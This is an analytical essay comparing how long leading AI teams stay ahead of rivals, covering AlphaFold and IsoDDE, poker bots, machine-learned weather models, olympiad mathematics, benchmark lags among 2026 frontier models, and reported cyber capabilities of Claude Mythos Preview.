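AlphaFold 2 is harder to explain this way. By 2020, other teams had known for two years that DeepMind was in the field. At least one other large technology company, Tencent, entered that year and finished behind the leading academics, although outsiders can't easily judge how hard it tried. DeepMind had also replaced most of its 2018 design. Earlier systems had used a statistical summary of the sequences of related proteins. The new one used the sequences directly, and its developers could train all its parts together to produce a finished structure.

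Other researchers were developing some of these ideas too. AlQuraishi had published an early system that predicted structure from sequence in one step, and his group had worked for two years on networks that handle shapes in three dimensions. He wrote that the networks' heavy computing needs had slowed the work. With more money his group might have got further, but nobody outside DeepMind seems to have been close to combining all the ideas. If several rich firms had started in 2018, each determined to win, they would probably have shortened DeepMind's lead considerably but not eliminated it.

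### How rivals caught up with AlphaFold 2

Academics overtook the first AlphaFold in about a year. The Baker group's trRosetta was more accurate and used a smaller network, much as AlQuraishi had predicted. DeepMind had helped by explaining its method in two talks at the 2018 conference. Other groups could evidently build on the idea without being able to reproduce the system. DeepMind's later paper was less useful to anyone who wanted to run the program, because the released code left out the part that prepares the input. The Oxford student and several colleagues tried hard to recreate that part from the written description but got no meaningful results.

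In 2020 DeepMind disclosed much less, and AlQuraishi complained that its talk contained almost no detail. But the Baker group released RoseTTAFold about seven months later, before DeepMind's full paper appeared. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, though some headlines said it had matched it. An outline of the method and the knowledge that it worked had been enough for the Baker group to close most of the gap in accuracy.

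Other groups used DeepMind's code to close the rest of the gap. AlQuraishi's group and others retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch in 2022 and matched the original's accuracy. At that year's contest, which DeepMind did not enter, no group stood out and most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*.

The scoring scale also made catching up easier. It ends at 100, so a system with a median above 90 had little room to improve its score while followers tried to match it. In its call for targets for the 2026 contest, CASP described a plateau in some key areas in 2024.

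### AlphaFold 3 and its rivals

DeepMind next took the lead in a wider task, predicting how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. It and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which makes these predictions, on 8 May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). DeepMind described the method in detail but withheld the code for six months, then released it for non-commercial use only.

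That gave drug companies a reason to pay for an alternative. According to Tamarind Bio's *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding*, a consortium of biotechnology and drug companies backed OpenFold3, an open rebuild. The start-up Chai Discovery, a group at MIT and the Chinese company ByteDance moved faster, all releasing similar systems within about eight months.

Other developers took about two years to match AlphaFold 3, longer than they took to release something similar. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* notes that many systems whose makers said they had matched or beaten it did worse in independent tests. By mid-2026, Tamarind's own tests had confirmed that three open systems, ESMFold2, ByteDance's Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, were better. On one test of predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, OpenDDE gets 70 per cent acceptably right, ESMFold2 58 per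 cent and AlphaFold 3 49 per cent, according to Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenDDE Online*.

On some tasks, rivals had only a small gap to close. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found AlphaFold 3 slightly better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting how proteins fit together, but the difference disappeared when researchers had AlphaFold 2 generate a very large number of predictions and chose among them. Anyone with the older, free system could therefore match the newer one on this task by spending more on computing.

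### Isomorphic Labs keeps its method secret

Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company that Hassabis also runs, announced a system called IsoDDE in February 2026 and published its results without explaining how to reproduce them. The company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins binding small molecules, the kind of compound in most pills, and made 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions for antibodies.

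Outside scientists disagreed about where the advantage came from. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* quotes AlQuraishi, who thought the results on unfamiliar molecules must reflect something new in the method. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that the company had sought access to drug makers' private data, so nobody outside could tell how much that had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the open system Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still making gains with public data.

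Five months later, Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) described OpenDDE in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*. It matched IsoDDE on several tests, though one of their own antibody comparisons still shows IsoDDE somewhat ahead. They trained it on public data and started from AlphaFold 3's published design, making its central part three times as wide. The paper names only seven contributors. Training took about 414,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $830,000 at two dollars an hour. For antibodies, then, a small team could come close to IsoDDE's performance without Isomorphic's data or methods.

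No rival is known to have matched IsoDDE on small molecules, so the catch-up time there is already almost ten months. Hua and colleagues did not design OpenDDE for them, and they found in early tests that performance on pairs of proteins did little to predict performance on small molecules.

The financial reward for trying to develop these systems has grown. Taylor (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*, reports the company's second multibillion-dollar fundraising in six months. MSD, known in the United States as Merck, became a partner two days later (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). But none of the company's drug candidates had reached clinical trials by then, so investors are paying for the system's potential value.

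### Which parts rivals could copy

| Leader's result | What rivals had to work from | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| First AlphaFold, 2018 | Two detailed talks | About a year |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | An outline, then full code after about seven months | About seven months to come close, under two years to match |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | A detailed paper, then restricted code | About two years |
| IsoDDE on antibodies, 2026 | Results only | About five months to come close |
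| IsoDDE on small molecules, 2026 | Results only | Almost ten months so far |

Rivals took the least time to approach the antibody result, probably because the public methods were already good and nobody had yet trained them on a large enough scale. This suggests that secrecy was not the main thing keeping rivals back. Computing power and published methods were the easiest parts to copy. Engineering took longer to copy, which would explain why so many early rebuilds of AlphaFold 3 fell short even though their makers had its paper. Unpublished know-how or private data may still protect IsoDDE's lead on small molecules, but less than a year has passed, which is too little time to tell.

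The team itself seems to be the hardest part to copy. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs produced all the leads in the table, and rivals had largely caught up with each one, or were about to, when the next appeared. The leads of 2018 and 2020 made the field famous, so they are not a fair test of the team's ability. But if five equally good teams had competed after 2020, the earlier winner would have had only a one in 25 chance of producing both of the next two large advances.

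That calculation depends on which advances count as large. Boltz-2, an open system, could predict how strongly a drug would bind to its target months before Isomorphic Labs announced that IsoDDE could do it better, and ESMFold2 has mapped far more proteins than AlphaFold. Counting these advances makes the record look less one-sided.

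## Comparing the explanations across fields

People write about Go, protein structure prediction and driverless taxis because one team got far ahead in each. Such cases can show how a particular lead came about, but not what makes leads likely. Suppose that 80 out of 100 fields have few serious rivals, and that the number of rivals makes no difference to who gets ahead. About 80 per cent of the single-team leads will then be in fields with few rivals, and anyone who looks only at those leads will wrongly conclude that weak competition caused them. To avoid this, we also need fields where rivals reached the same result at about the same time, such as poker, weather forecasting and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

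### Poker

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker in which players can bet as much as they have. Neither can see the other's cards, so the right move depends on what the earlier bets reveal. The game has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Until 2016 most programmers shrank it to about 10¹⁴, worked out a strategy for the smaller game in advance, and matched each real situation to one in that game. Programs of this kind still lost to good professionals.

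Two university groups then succeeded at almost the same time. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities. The program recalculates its strategy at every decision, looking a few moves ahead and using neural networks to estimate the value of later play. Between 7 November and 12 December 2016, it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won an average of 49 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and professionals consider 5 big blinds per 100 hands a sizeable margin.

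Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, played from a prepared strategy early in each hand and recalculated in finer detail towards the end. According to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, it finished a 120,000-hand match against four of the world's best poker specialists on 30 January 2017, $1,766,250 in chips ahead. The big blind was $100, so Libratus won about 15 big blinds per 100 hands.

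Libratus's win came seven weeks after DeepStack's last match, but whether the two results are comparable is debatable. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), which Libratus's developers co-wrote, points out that DeepStack's opponents were not elite players and that it never beat the best earlier programs. DeepStack may have won by a larger margin because its opponents were weaker. If only wins against elite players count, Libratus is another case of one team leading alone.

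Ten teams entered the 2016 computer poker championship (Spice, 2016, *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*), but most were far behind. Moravčík and colleagues tested four older programs, including top entries from that year, against a method designed to exploit their weaknesses. All four lost at least four times as much as a player who folds every hand. The same method could not beat Alberta's DeepStack. Alberta therefore had one serious rival, Carnegie Mellon, without which poker might now be a famous example of one team leading a field alone.

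The Libratus and DeepStack groups developed their methods independently, but built on the same earlier research. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) presents Libratus's main technique as an improvement on several published ones, including one that Alberta researchers had introduced in 2014. Brown and Sandholm had also put an early version of the paper online in 2016. Both groups had plenty of computing power too. Libratus used about 600 of the 846 nodes of a publicly funded supercomputer, and DeepStack's training took more than a million processor-core hours.

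Winning brought little money directly. The $200,000 purse at the Libratus match went to the human players. Quartz reports that the US Army was giving the Carnegie Mellon laboratory more than $100,000 a year, and that a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, one of Libratus's developers, later had a two-year, $10 million Army contract. Academics could also benefit from coming second, because they could define a first of their own. *Skill Trumps Luck* (2017), a press release from Alberta's AI institute, Amii, calls DeepStack the first program to outplay professionals at this game, while Carnegie Mellon calls Libratus the first to beat the best professionals. Both groups published their results in *Science*.

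### Weather forecasting

Forecasters have traditionally used supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund jointly, runs the system that others use as a benchmark. It also publishes a detailed record of past weather that anyone can use to train a neural network.

Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues recall in *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (2023) that ECMWF at first found the idea of using such networks interesting but thought it unlikely to lead to working forecasts, and so a poor use of its resources. Technology companies then made rapid progress between February 2022 and April 2023.

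Nvidia's FourCastNet, released in February 2022, had errors about 39 per cent larger than ECMWF's in five-day forecasts of a standard measure of pressure patterns. On 3 November, *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reported that a Huawei system had errors 11 per cent smaller than ECMWF's on the same measure. Google DeepMind's system followed in late December. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that it beat ECMWF's main forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and Pangu-Weather on 250 of 252.

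A rival overtook Huawei in about seven weeks. GraphCast took four weeks to train, so DeepMind must have been well into the work before Huawei's paper appeared. GraphCast was better on 250 of 252 measures, but that count doesn't show the size of its lead. On the pressure measure, its errors were 7 to 14 per cent smaller than ECMWF's, depending on how far ahead it was forecasting. Huawei's 11 per cent falls within that range, so the gap between their scores was probably modest, although the two papers made their comparisons differently. Matthew Chantry of ECMWF told the Financial Times that GraphCast was consistently better than Huawei's and Nvidia's models, according to the NZ Herald.

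Axios' *The race is on to bring AI to weather forecasting* (2023) lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei as competitors, so the leader had two or three serious rivals. Entry was cheap for companies of that size. Huawei trained four networks for about 15 days each on 192 graphics chips, or about 276,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $550,000 at two dollars an hour. More teams soon followed, and by August 2023 *WeatherBench 2* (2023) was comparing many models on one test. In February 2025, ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own neural network. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the network beats the centre's physics-based system on the vast majority of measures.

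The World Meteorological Organization's *New study shows socio-economic benefits of weather observations* puts the possible gain from better forecasts to industries such as farming and energy at more than $160 billion a year. A technology company can collect only a small part of that, because public agencies give most forecasts away. But even a slightly worse model than the leader's has some commercial value, because a rival could use it in its own products. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announces that the company's latest model supplies forecasts to Search, Maps, Gemini and its cloud service.

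### Olympiad mathematics

Each year, the International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six very hard problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. DeepMind announced the same two days later. Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both scored 35 points out of 42 and solved the same five problems. Only DeepMind had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and the olympiad certified its score. DeepMind's own account is Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

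Few people had expected even one such result. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at around 18 per cent. It also mentions a third company, the start-up Harmonic, which was due to report on 28 July. Harmonic announced a gold-level result that day, so OpenAI had at least two serious rivals.

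The two-day gap is the time between the companies' announcements. New problems appear only once a year, so one company's model could have been good enough months before the other's without anyone outside knowing. The scores don't show which model was better either, because the sixth problem was much harder than the rest and a somewhat better model would still have scored 35. DeepMind had also been alone at silver-medal level from July 2024 until OpenAI's announcement, so the catch-up time was nearly twelve months for silver and two days for gold.

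Others soon reached gold as well. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), which appeared the same month, reports that the leading public models could not win even a bronze medal when simply given the problems. They reached gold when the researchers had a model check and correct its own proofs repeatedly. The researchers had the advantage of already knowing that gold was possible. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described a gold-level model in November. Two further papers, *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), explain how to train one.

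An olympiad medal earns an AI company nothing directly. But according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said its model used general-purpose techniques and was not built for the olympiad. Better reasoning helps sell such a model whether its maker comes first or second, so the reward for second place was high.

### Eight cases side by side

The counts below are judgements and exclude the leader. "Weak competition" in the last column also covers the opposite case, where rivals were strong and the lead was short.

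| Field and result | Serious rivals | Reward for second place | Catch-up time | Method published? | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, AlphaGo Zero (2017) | One at most before AlphaGo, at least two afterwards | Low | Months to beat top humans, up to two years to match the program | Yes | Weak competition, with some capability |
| Protein structure, AlphaFold 2 (2020) | One at most, among 145 other entries | Fairly low | Seven months to come close, under two years to match | Outline first, code after seven months | Capability and weak competition together |
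| Dota 2, OpenAI Five (2019) | None known | Very low | More than seven and a half years so far | Yes | Weak competition |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar (2019) | One or two, after AlphaStar | Low | About seven years so far | Yes | Weak competition |
| Driverless taxis, Waymo (2020) | Several, though some left | High | Twenty months for a first paid service, over six years so far for its US scale | Very little | Capability, with an early start |
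| Poker, DeepStack (2016) | One | Low in money, good for academics | Seven weeks | Yes, including the earlier methods | None fits well |
| Weather, Pangu-Weather (2022) | Two or three | Moderate | Seven weeks | Yes | Weak competition (rivals were strong) |
| Olympiad gold (2025) | At least two | High | Two days | Very little at first | Weak competition (rivals were strong) |

Selection is missing from the last column because it cannot put a team ahead in any one field. But the table allows a rough test of whether DeepMind's way of choosing problems is enough to produce a lead. Hassabis names proteins, weather and mathematics as problems that meet his conditions. DeepMind finished far ahead in proteins, slightly ahead in weather and level with OpenAI at the 2025 mathematics olympiad. Choosing problems that suit AI may explain why DeepMind did well in all three fields, but something else must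 explain why it led alone only in proteins.

Weak competition explains more of the leads in the table than any other factor. Hardly anyone tried to follow OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, and those leads have lasted longest. Several rich companies worked on weather and mathematics, and no team led either field alone for long.

If a general capability advantage were the main cause, the same laboratory should win by wide margins wherever it competes. DeepMind's record in weather and mathematics is evidence against this. It had the same owner, similar computing power and many excellent researchers in all these projects, but its margin shrank when its rivals had comparable computing power and researchers. The record is still consistent with a team having an advantage at one kind of problem, as DeepMind may have had with proteins.

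Publishing a method shortens a lead only if somebody wants to use it, and rivals who are already close may not need it. OpenAI described in detail how it trained OpenAI Five, but nobody matched the system. OpenAI and DeepMind disclosed little about their olympiad models, yet other teams reached the same score.

### The cases that separate the explanations

We can learn little from most of the rows about which cause matters, because several causes would produce the same result. In Dota 2, for example, the reward was low and there were no serious rivals, either of which could explain a long lead. Proteins, taxis and poker are more useful because at least one explanation would have led us to expect a different result.

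Protein structure prediction had many entrants but hardly any serious rivals to the leading team, which was far ahead. Weather forecasting is a useful comparison because it also had free public data, an agreed way of scoring and an established institution that had failed to invest. The obvious difference is that weather forecasting attracted Huawei and Nvidia, while the drug companies stayed out of protein prediction and nobody took their place. This suggests that rivals' resources mattered more than their number.

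The problems also differed, though. In weather forecasting, Huawei adapted a Transformer, while DeepMind used a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points on a mesh. Both designs beat ECMWF's forecast, so more than one approach evidently worked. In protein prediction, no other team had a working alternative in 2020, so capability still gets some of the credit for AlphaFold 2.

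Driverless taxis are the clearest exception to the idea that a large reward soon ends a lead. The mathematics models also came out of a very valuable market, but the leader's rivals were only days behind. One likely reason for the difference is that mathematics teams find out sooner whether an idea works. They can run a new model on old olympiad problems overnight, and a mistake only wastes time. However large the reward, a taxi company needs millions of miles of driving to test its safety, and one bad accident can ruin it.

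In poker, the leading team had one serious rival and the work had little commercial value, yet the two teams succeeded almost together. If the rival had a steady success rate of 0.25 per year, as in the earlier model, its chance of finishing within seven weeks of the first team would be about 3 per cent. The model treats the teams as independent, but these two had competed for years, read each other's papers and measured progress on the same standard game, so they were likely to be ready at similar times. Low commercial value does not produce a long lead if a well-matched competitor is already working on the problem for other reasons.

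The poker results also weaken one explanation for the protein result, that universities cannot keep up with a company on a large computing problem. Two university groups beat professional poker players without a technology company's budget. The academic protein groups may have fallen behind because they had much less computing power than DeepMind, not because academics are bad at this kind of work. But a few people can build a poker program, and protein prediction may need a larger team.

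### How far eight cases can go

The table can't show how common single-team leads are, because its eight fields were chosen by outcome. Five were included because one team led for a long time, and the other three because no team did.

The counts of serious rivals are open to dispute, and hindsight affects them. People tend to judge how hard a team was trying by whether it caught up. If Tencent had come a close second in the 2020 protein contest, few people would doubt that it was a serious rival. This bias makes the link between serious rivals and short leads look stronger than it is.

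The catch-up times have a similar weakness because, as with Waymo, they depend on which result a rival has to match. Different choices would change even the order of the cases.

The fields in the table also overlap. DeepMind competed in five of the eight, and four of the eight are games in which a program can learn by playing against itself. The causes tend to change together too. A larger reward brings in more rivals, gives each more money and makes the leader more secretive, so we cannot tell from a few cases how much each of these matters. Even if we reduced reward, rivals and publication to yes-or-no questions, there would be eight possible combinations, with an average of one case for each. The result of a statistical test on such data would look precise but depend mostly on how someone had filled in the table.

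A better dataset would begin with a list of tasks chosen before anyone knew the results, such as every AI contest and benchmark that opened in a given year, even those that nobody won or that were later forgotten. For each task, researchers would decide in advance what counts as matching a result. They would then record every team's best score at regular intervals, not only when a laboratory announced a success.

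Researchers would also need each team's staff, spending, computing power, and start and stop dates, as well as what it told others about its method. Judges who did not know the results could use this information to decide which teams were serious. To measure the reward for second place, researchers would have to track what runners-up later gained from their work in sales, grants or jobs. Where no rival had caught up, they would record the length of the lead to date as a minimum, because leaving these cases out would remove the longest leads.

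Some of this data already exists. The protein and poker contests published results for all their entrants, and *WeatherBench 2* gives weather models a common test. Spending data is much harder to find, especially for projects that companies abandoned. A researcher could start by asking the entrants in one contest for their budgets and computing use before the results come out, because teams have more reason to understate their effort once they know they have lost.

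## How close rivals are in general-purpose AI

Few fields have a record of every team's scores over time, but general-purpose AI has much of one. Outside testers have run the same tests on hundreds of models, including many that attracted no attention. They can use these scores to work out how far behind a rival is in days as well as in points. The answer depends a good deal on which test they use and what they count as a release.

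### Turning a score into a lag

To find how far behind a model is, a researcher takes its score and looks for the first day on which any earlier model had scored as high:

lag = date the rival reached the score − date the frontier first reached it

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind publicly available proprietary models. Raschka used the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale and comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 337. Its weights became public on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September. Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December with a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175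 days earlier.

Raschka gives lags of 93 days for Kimi and 177 for Ergo as of 3 December. These are longer than the catch-up times of 64 and 175 days because they count up to the present, and they grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The lags are useful to someone choosing a model today, but the catch-up times are the right figures for comparisons with other fields.

A lag in days doesn't show how far the frontier has moved since. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. It was 31 points ahead of Kimi, which was only 14 points ahead of Ergo. The 31-point gap can't be measured in days until an open-weight model scores 368.

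It is also unclear whether these lags are shrinking. Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that the lags are shrinking. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and tests each era's models on the benchmarks of the time. In each era, one lab jumped ahead, and the others worked out what it had done and caught up. Open models took about half as long to catch the first closed model of each era as they had in the previous era.

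Both findings may be right, because Cloutier and colleagues measure catch-up time from the beginning of an era, while Raschka measures it from the first frontier model to reach the same score. But three eras allow only two comparisons, which is very little evidence for a rule that catch-up times halve.

### The same models on different tests

Most rankings of current models use another measure from the same company, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes it as a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Each category counts for a quarter of the score.

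The company often replaces tests that have become too easy, so a score means little without the index's version number. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 when it led the index in early 2026, but 30 on the version in use that September. Raschka therefore warns that a difference between scores from two versions may reflect the tests as much as the models.

One might hope that a new version would at least leave the gaps between models alone. It doesn't:

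| Comparison | 3 September 2026 | Version 4.3, later that month | Version 5, 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Fable ahead by 5 | Level | Astra ahead by at least 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Argon not yet out | Level | Astra ahead by 7 |
| Overall leader and best open-weight model | No figure | Leader ahead by 3 | Leader ahead by 12 |

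The first column comes from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The tie between Astra and Argon comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and the remaining figures from the company's announcements of version 4.3 and version 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro is counted as an open-weight model in the last figure in the table, although its weights were not yet public on 27 October. The best models that people could download that day were 26 points behind.

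Gaps can change in this way for several reasons. A harder test spreads out the best models when they all scored near the maximum on the old one. Sixty per cent of version 5 comes from tests with private questions or answers, so a model that had done well partly because it had seen similar questions would lose that advantage. The weight given to each skill also matters. On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, but Astra was ahead in both science tests, by 63 to 59 and by 72 to 61. If science had counted for roughly 35 per cent of the index instead of 25, they would have been level.

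These choices directly affect the measured lags. Artificial Analysis published GPT-6 Astra's score on 3 September. On version 4.3, Google matched it 27 days later, on 30 September, with Gemini 4 Argon. On version 5, Argon falls well short, and the first Google model to match Astra is Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out on 28 October. That makes the lag 55 days, about twice as long.

### Models that few people can use

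Google first released Argon and Carbon only to selected users. According to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), paying subscribers got Argon about two weeks after its launch, and Google gave no date for offering Carbon to consumers. Customers without special access may have had no Google model that matched Astra on version 5 until 18 November, when the company released Gemini 4 Neon to everyone. Measured that way, the catch-up time is 76 days.

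A larger problem is that labs have models that nobody outside can use at all. Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score privately long before they released anything. If the holding time is how long a lab keeps a model after it can reach the score, then

true lag = lag between releases + leader's holding time − rival's holding time

Suppose two models come out 64 days apart. If the leader held its model for 120 days before release and the rival held its model for 30, the true lag is 154 days. If those holding times are swapped, the lag is minus 26 days, meaning the lab that released second had its model first.

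The error would cancel out if all labs held their models for about the same time. Equal delays seem unlikely, because a lab has the most reason to hold back a model with dangerous abilities. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Claude Fable 5 led the index by four points in June 2026 while it was unavailable. Release dates are therefore least reliable for the models that matter most to a debate about one lab gaining great power.

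### First place in October and November 2026

These are the top three models on version 5 of the Intelligence Index after each announcement:

| Date | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 57 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI), 55 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), about 62 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 |
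| 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra, about 62 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google), 61 |

Google took first place from Anthropic the day after version 5 appeared (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and Anthropic had regained it by 17 November. Fable 5.2's score of 65 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Astra's score is an estimate based on Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts it five points above GPT-6 Astra. Carbon and Opus 5.5 each gained a point between October and November, probably because of a small revision to the index, so a one-point gap means very little.

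At the end of November, four points separated the best models of the three leading companies. Google had gained nine points in the four weeks between Argon and Carbon, so four points is not much of a lead. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also costs far more to run than Neon, at $26.54 per task compared with $6.44 at list prices, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Some of Fable 5.2's lead may come from working longer on each task, since Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. On a separate index for coding agents, Neon scored 59 and Fable 5.2 scored 58.

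Larger gaps earlier in the year also closed quickly. In June, Fable 5 was five points ahead of OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.5. By 17 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind Fable 5, and Kimi K3 was three points behind (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

These small, brief leads roughly match what the weak-competition explanation predicts for a valuable market. A company with a large capability advantage should have stayed in front for longer. Fable 5.2 may yet do so, since it still led on 3 December, but that was only 16 days after the first ranking it topped.

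### Google's half-year behind

Early in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was four points ahead of the next model, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In April, Gemini shared first place with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Huxiu. Both rivals then released stronger models and Google did not. By August, the news site TechCentral was reporting on Google's efforts to catch up in *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026).

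Before Argon, Google was about 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the September version of the index. Its best model was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller, cheaper model that Artificial Analysis puts 12 points below Argon, which is level with Astra. Part of the gap was due to timing. Google had not released a large model for more than seven months, and nobody outside the company knows how good its unreleased models were in the summer. It then released four models in seven weeks and regained first place about half a year after losing it.

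Google DeepMind was the lab that fell behind, although it had led in Go and protein structure prediction and could use Google's own chips. Whatever put it so far ahead in those fields did not keep it ahead in general-purpose AI. But few companies could have paid for its recovery. Huxiu reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, made $51.4 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026 and that its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. A poorer company that fell 12 points behind might have left the field, as most of Waymo's early competitors did. Short catch-up times among three very large companies don't mean that a newcomer could catch up too.

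### Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent candidate for a lone lead is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. Through its Project Glasswing programme, the company gave access to organisations that maintain important software so they could repair the flaws first.

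The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* quotes its conclusion that Mythos was "a step up over previous frontier models" when such abilities were already improving fast. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts at one simulated network attack, and no other model succeeded. AISI said that the model could break into poorly protected systems, but it had not yet tested the model against networks with active defenders. It expected other developers to produce similar models.

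#### How far above trend it was

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most thorough attempt to measure the lead. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one score and fits a straight-line trend to the progress of AI models since early 2025. Most of the tests measure exploit development, which means writing code that uses a known flaw to break into a system. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of one to five).

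Mythos was probably well above trend, although the intervals overlap. If the two models came out at about the same time, the gap equals roughly four months of progress at the earlier rate. That is a big lead for a general-purpose model, but far smaller than that of AlphaGo Zero, which was perhaps ten years ahead of its field's trend.

Epoch AI found two reasons why some observers saw no lead for Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5 in the early scores. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, instead of the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the tests were also so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. The gap became clear only when researchers introduced harder tests.

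Mythos's lead in finding flaws was less certain. Serious flaws recorded among 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing's members up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

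There is less sign of a jump outside cybersecurity. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, tried the successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The results were consistent with ordinary progress along the trend, although the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do. The selection effect also applies to the skills of a single model, because observers will naturally talk about the one where it is furthest ahead.

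Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fit the existing trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. He thinks the renewed ability to build bigger models was itself a kind of break from the trend, though. If he is right, Anthropic's advantage came mostly from scale, which rivals could buy, so its lead should not have lasted long.

#### When others caught up

Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI lasted about five months at most, at least on one important test. In early September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the maximum score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 real flaws in a browser component into working attacks. ExploitBench was one of the tests behind Mythos Preview's high score on Epoch AI's scale. OpenAI may have caught up sooner with an earlier model, or may still have been behind on tests of whole attacks against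 a network.

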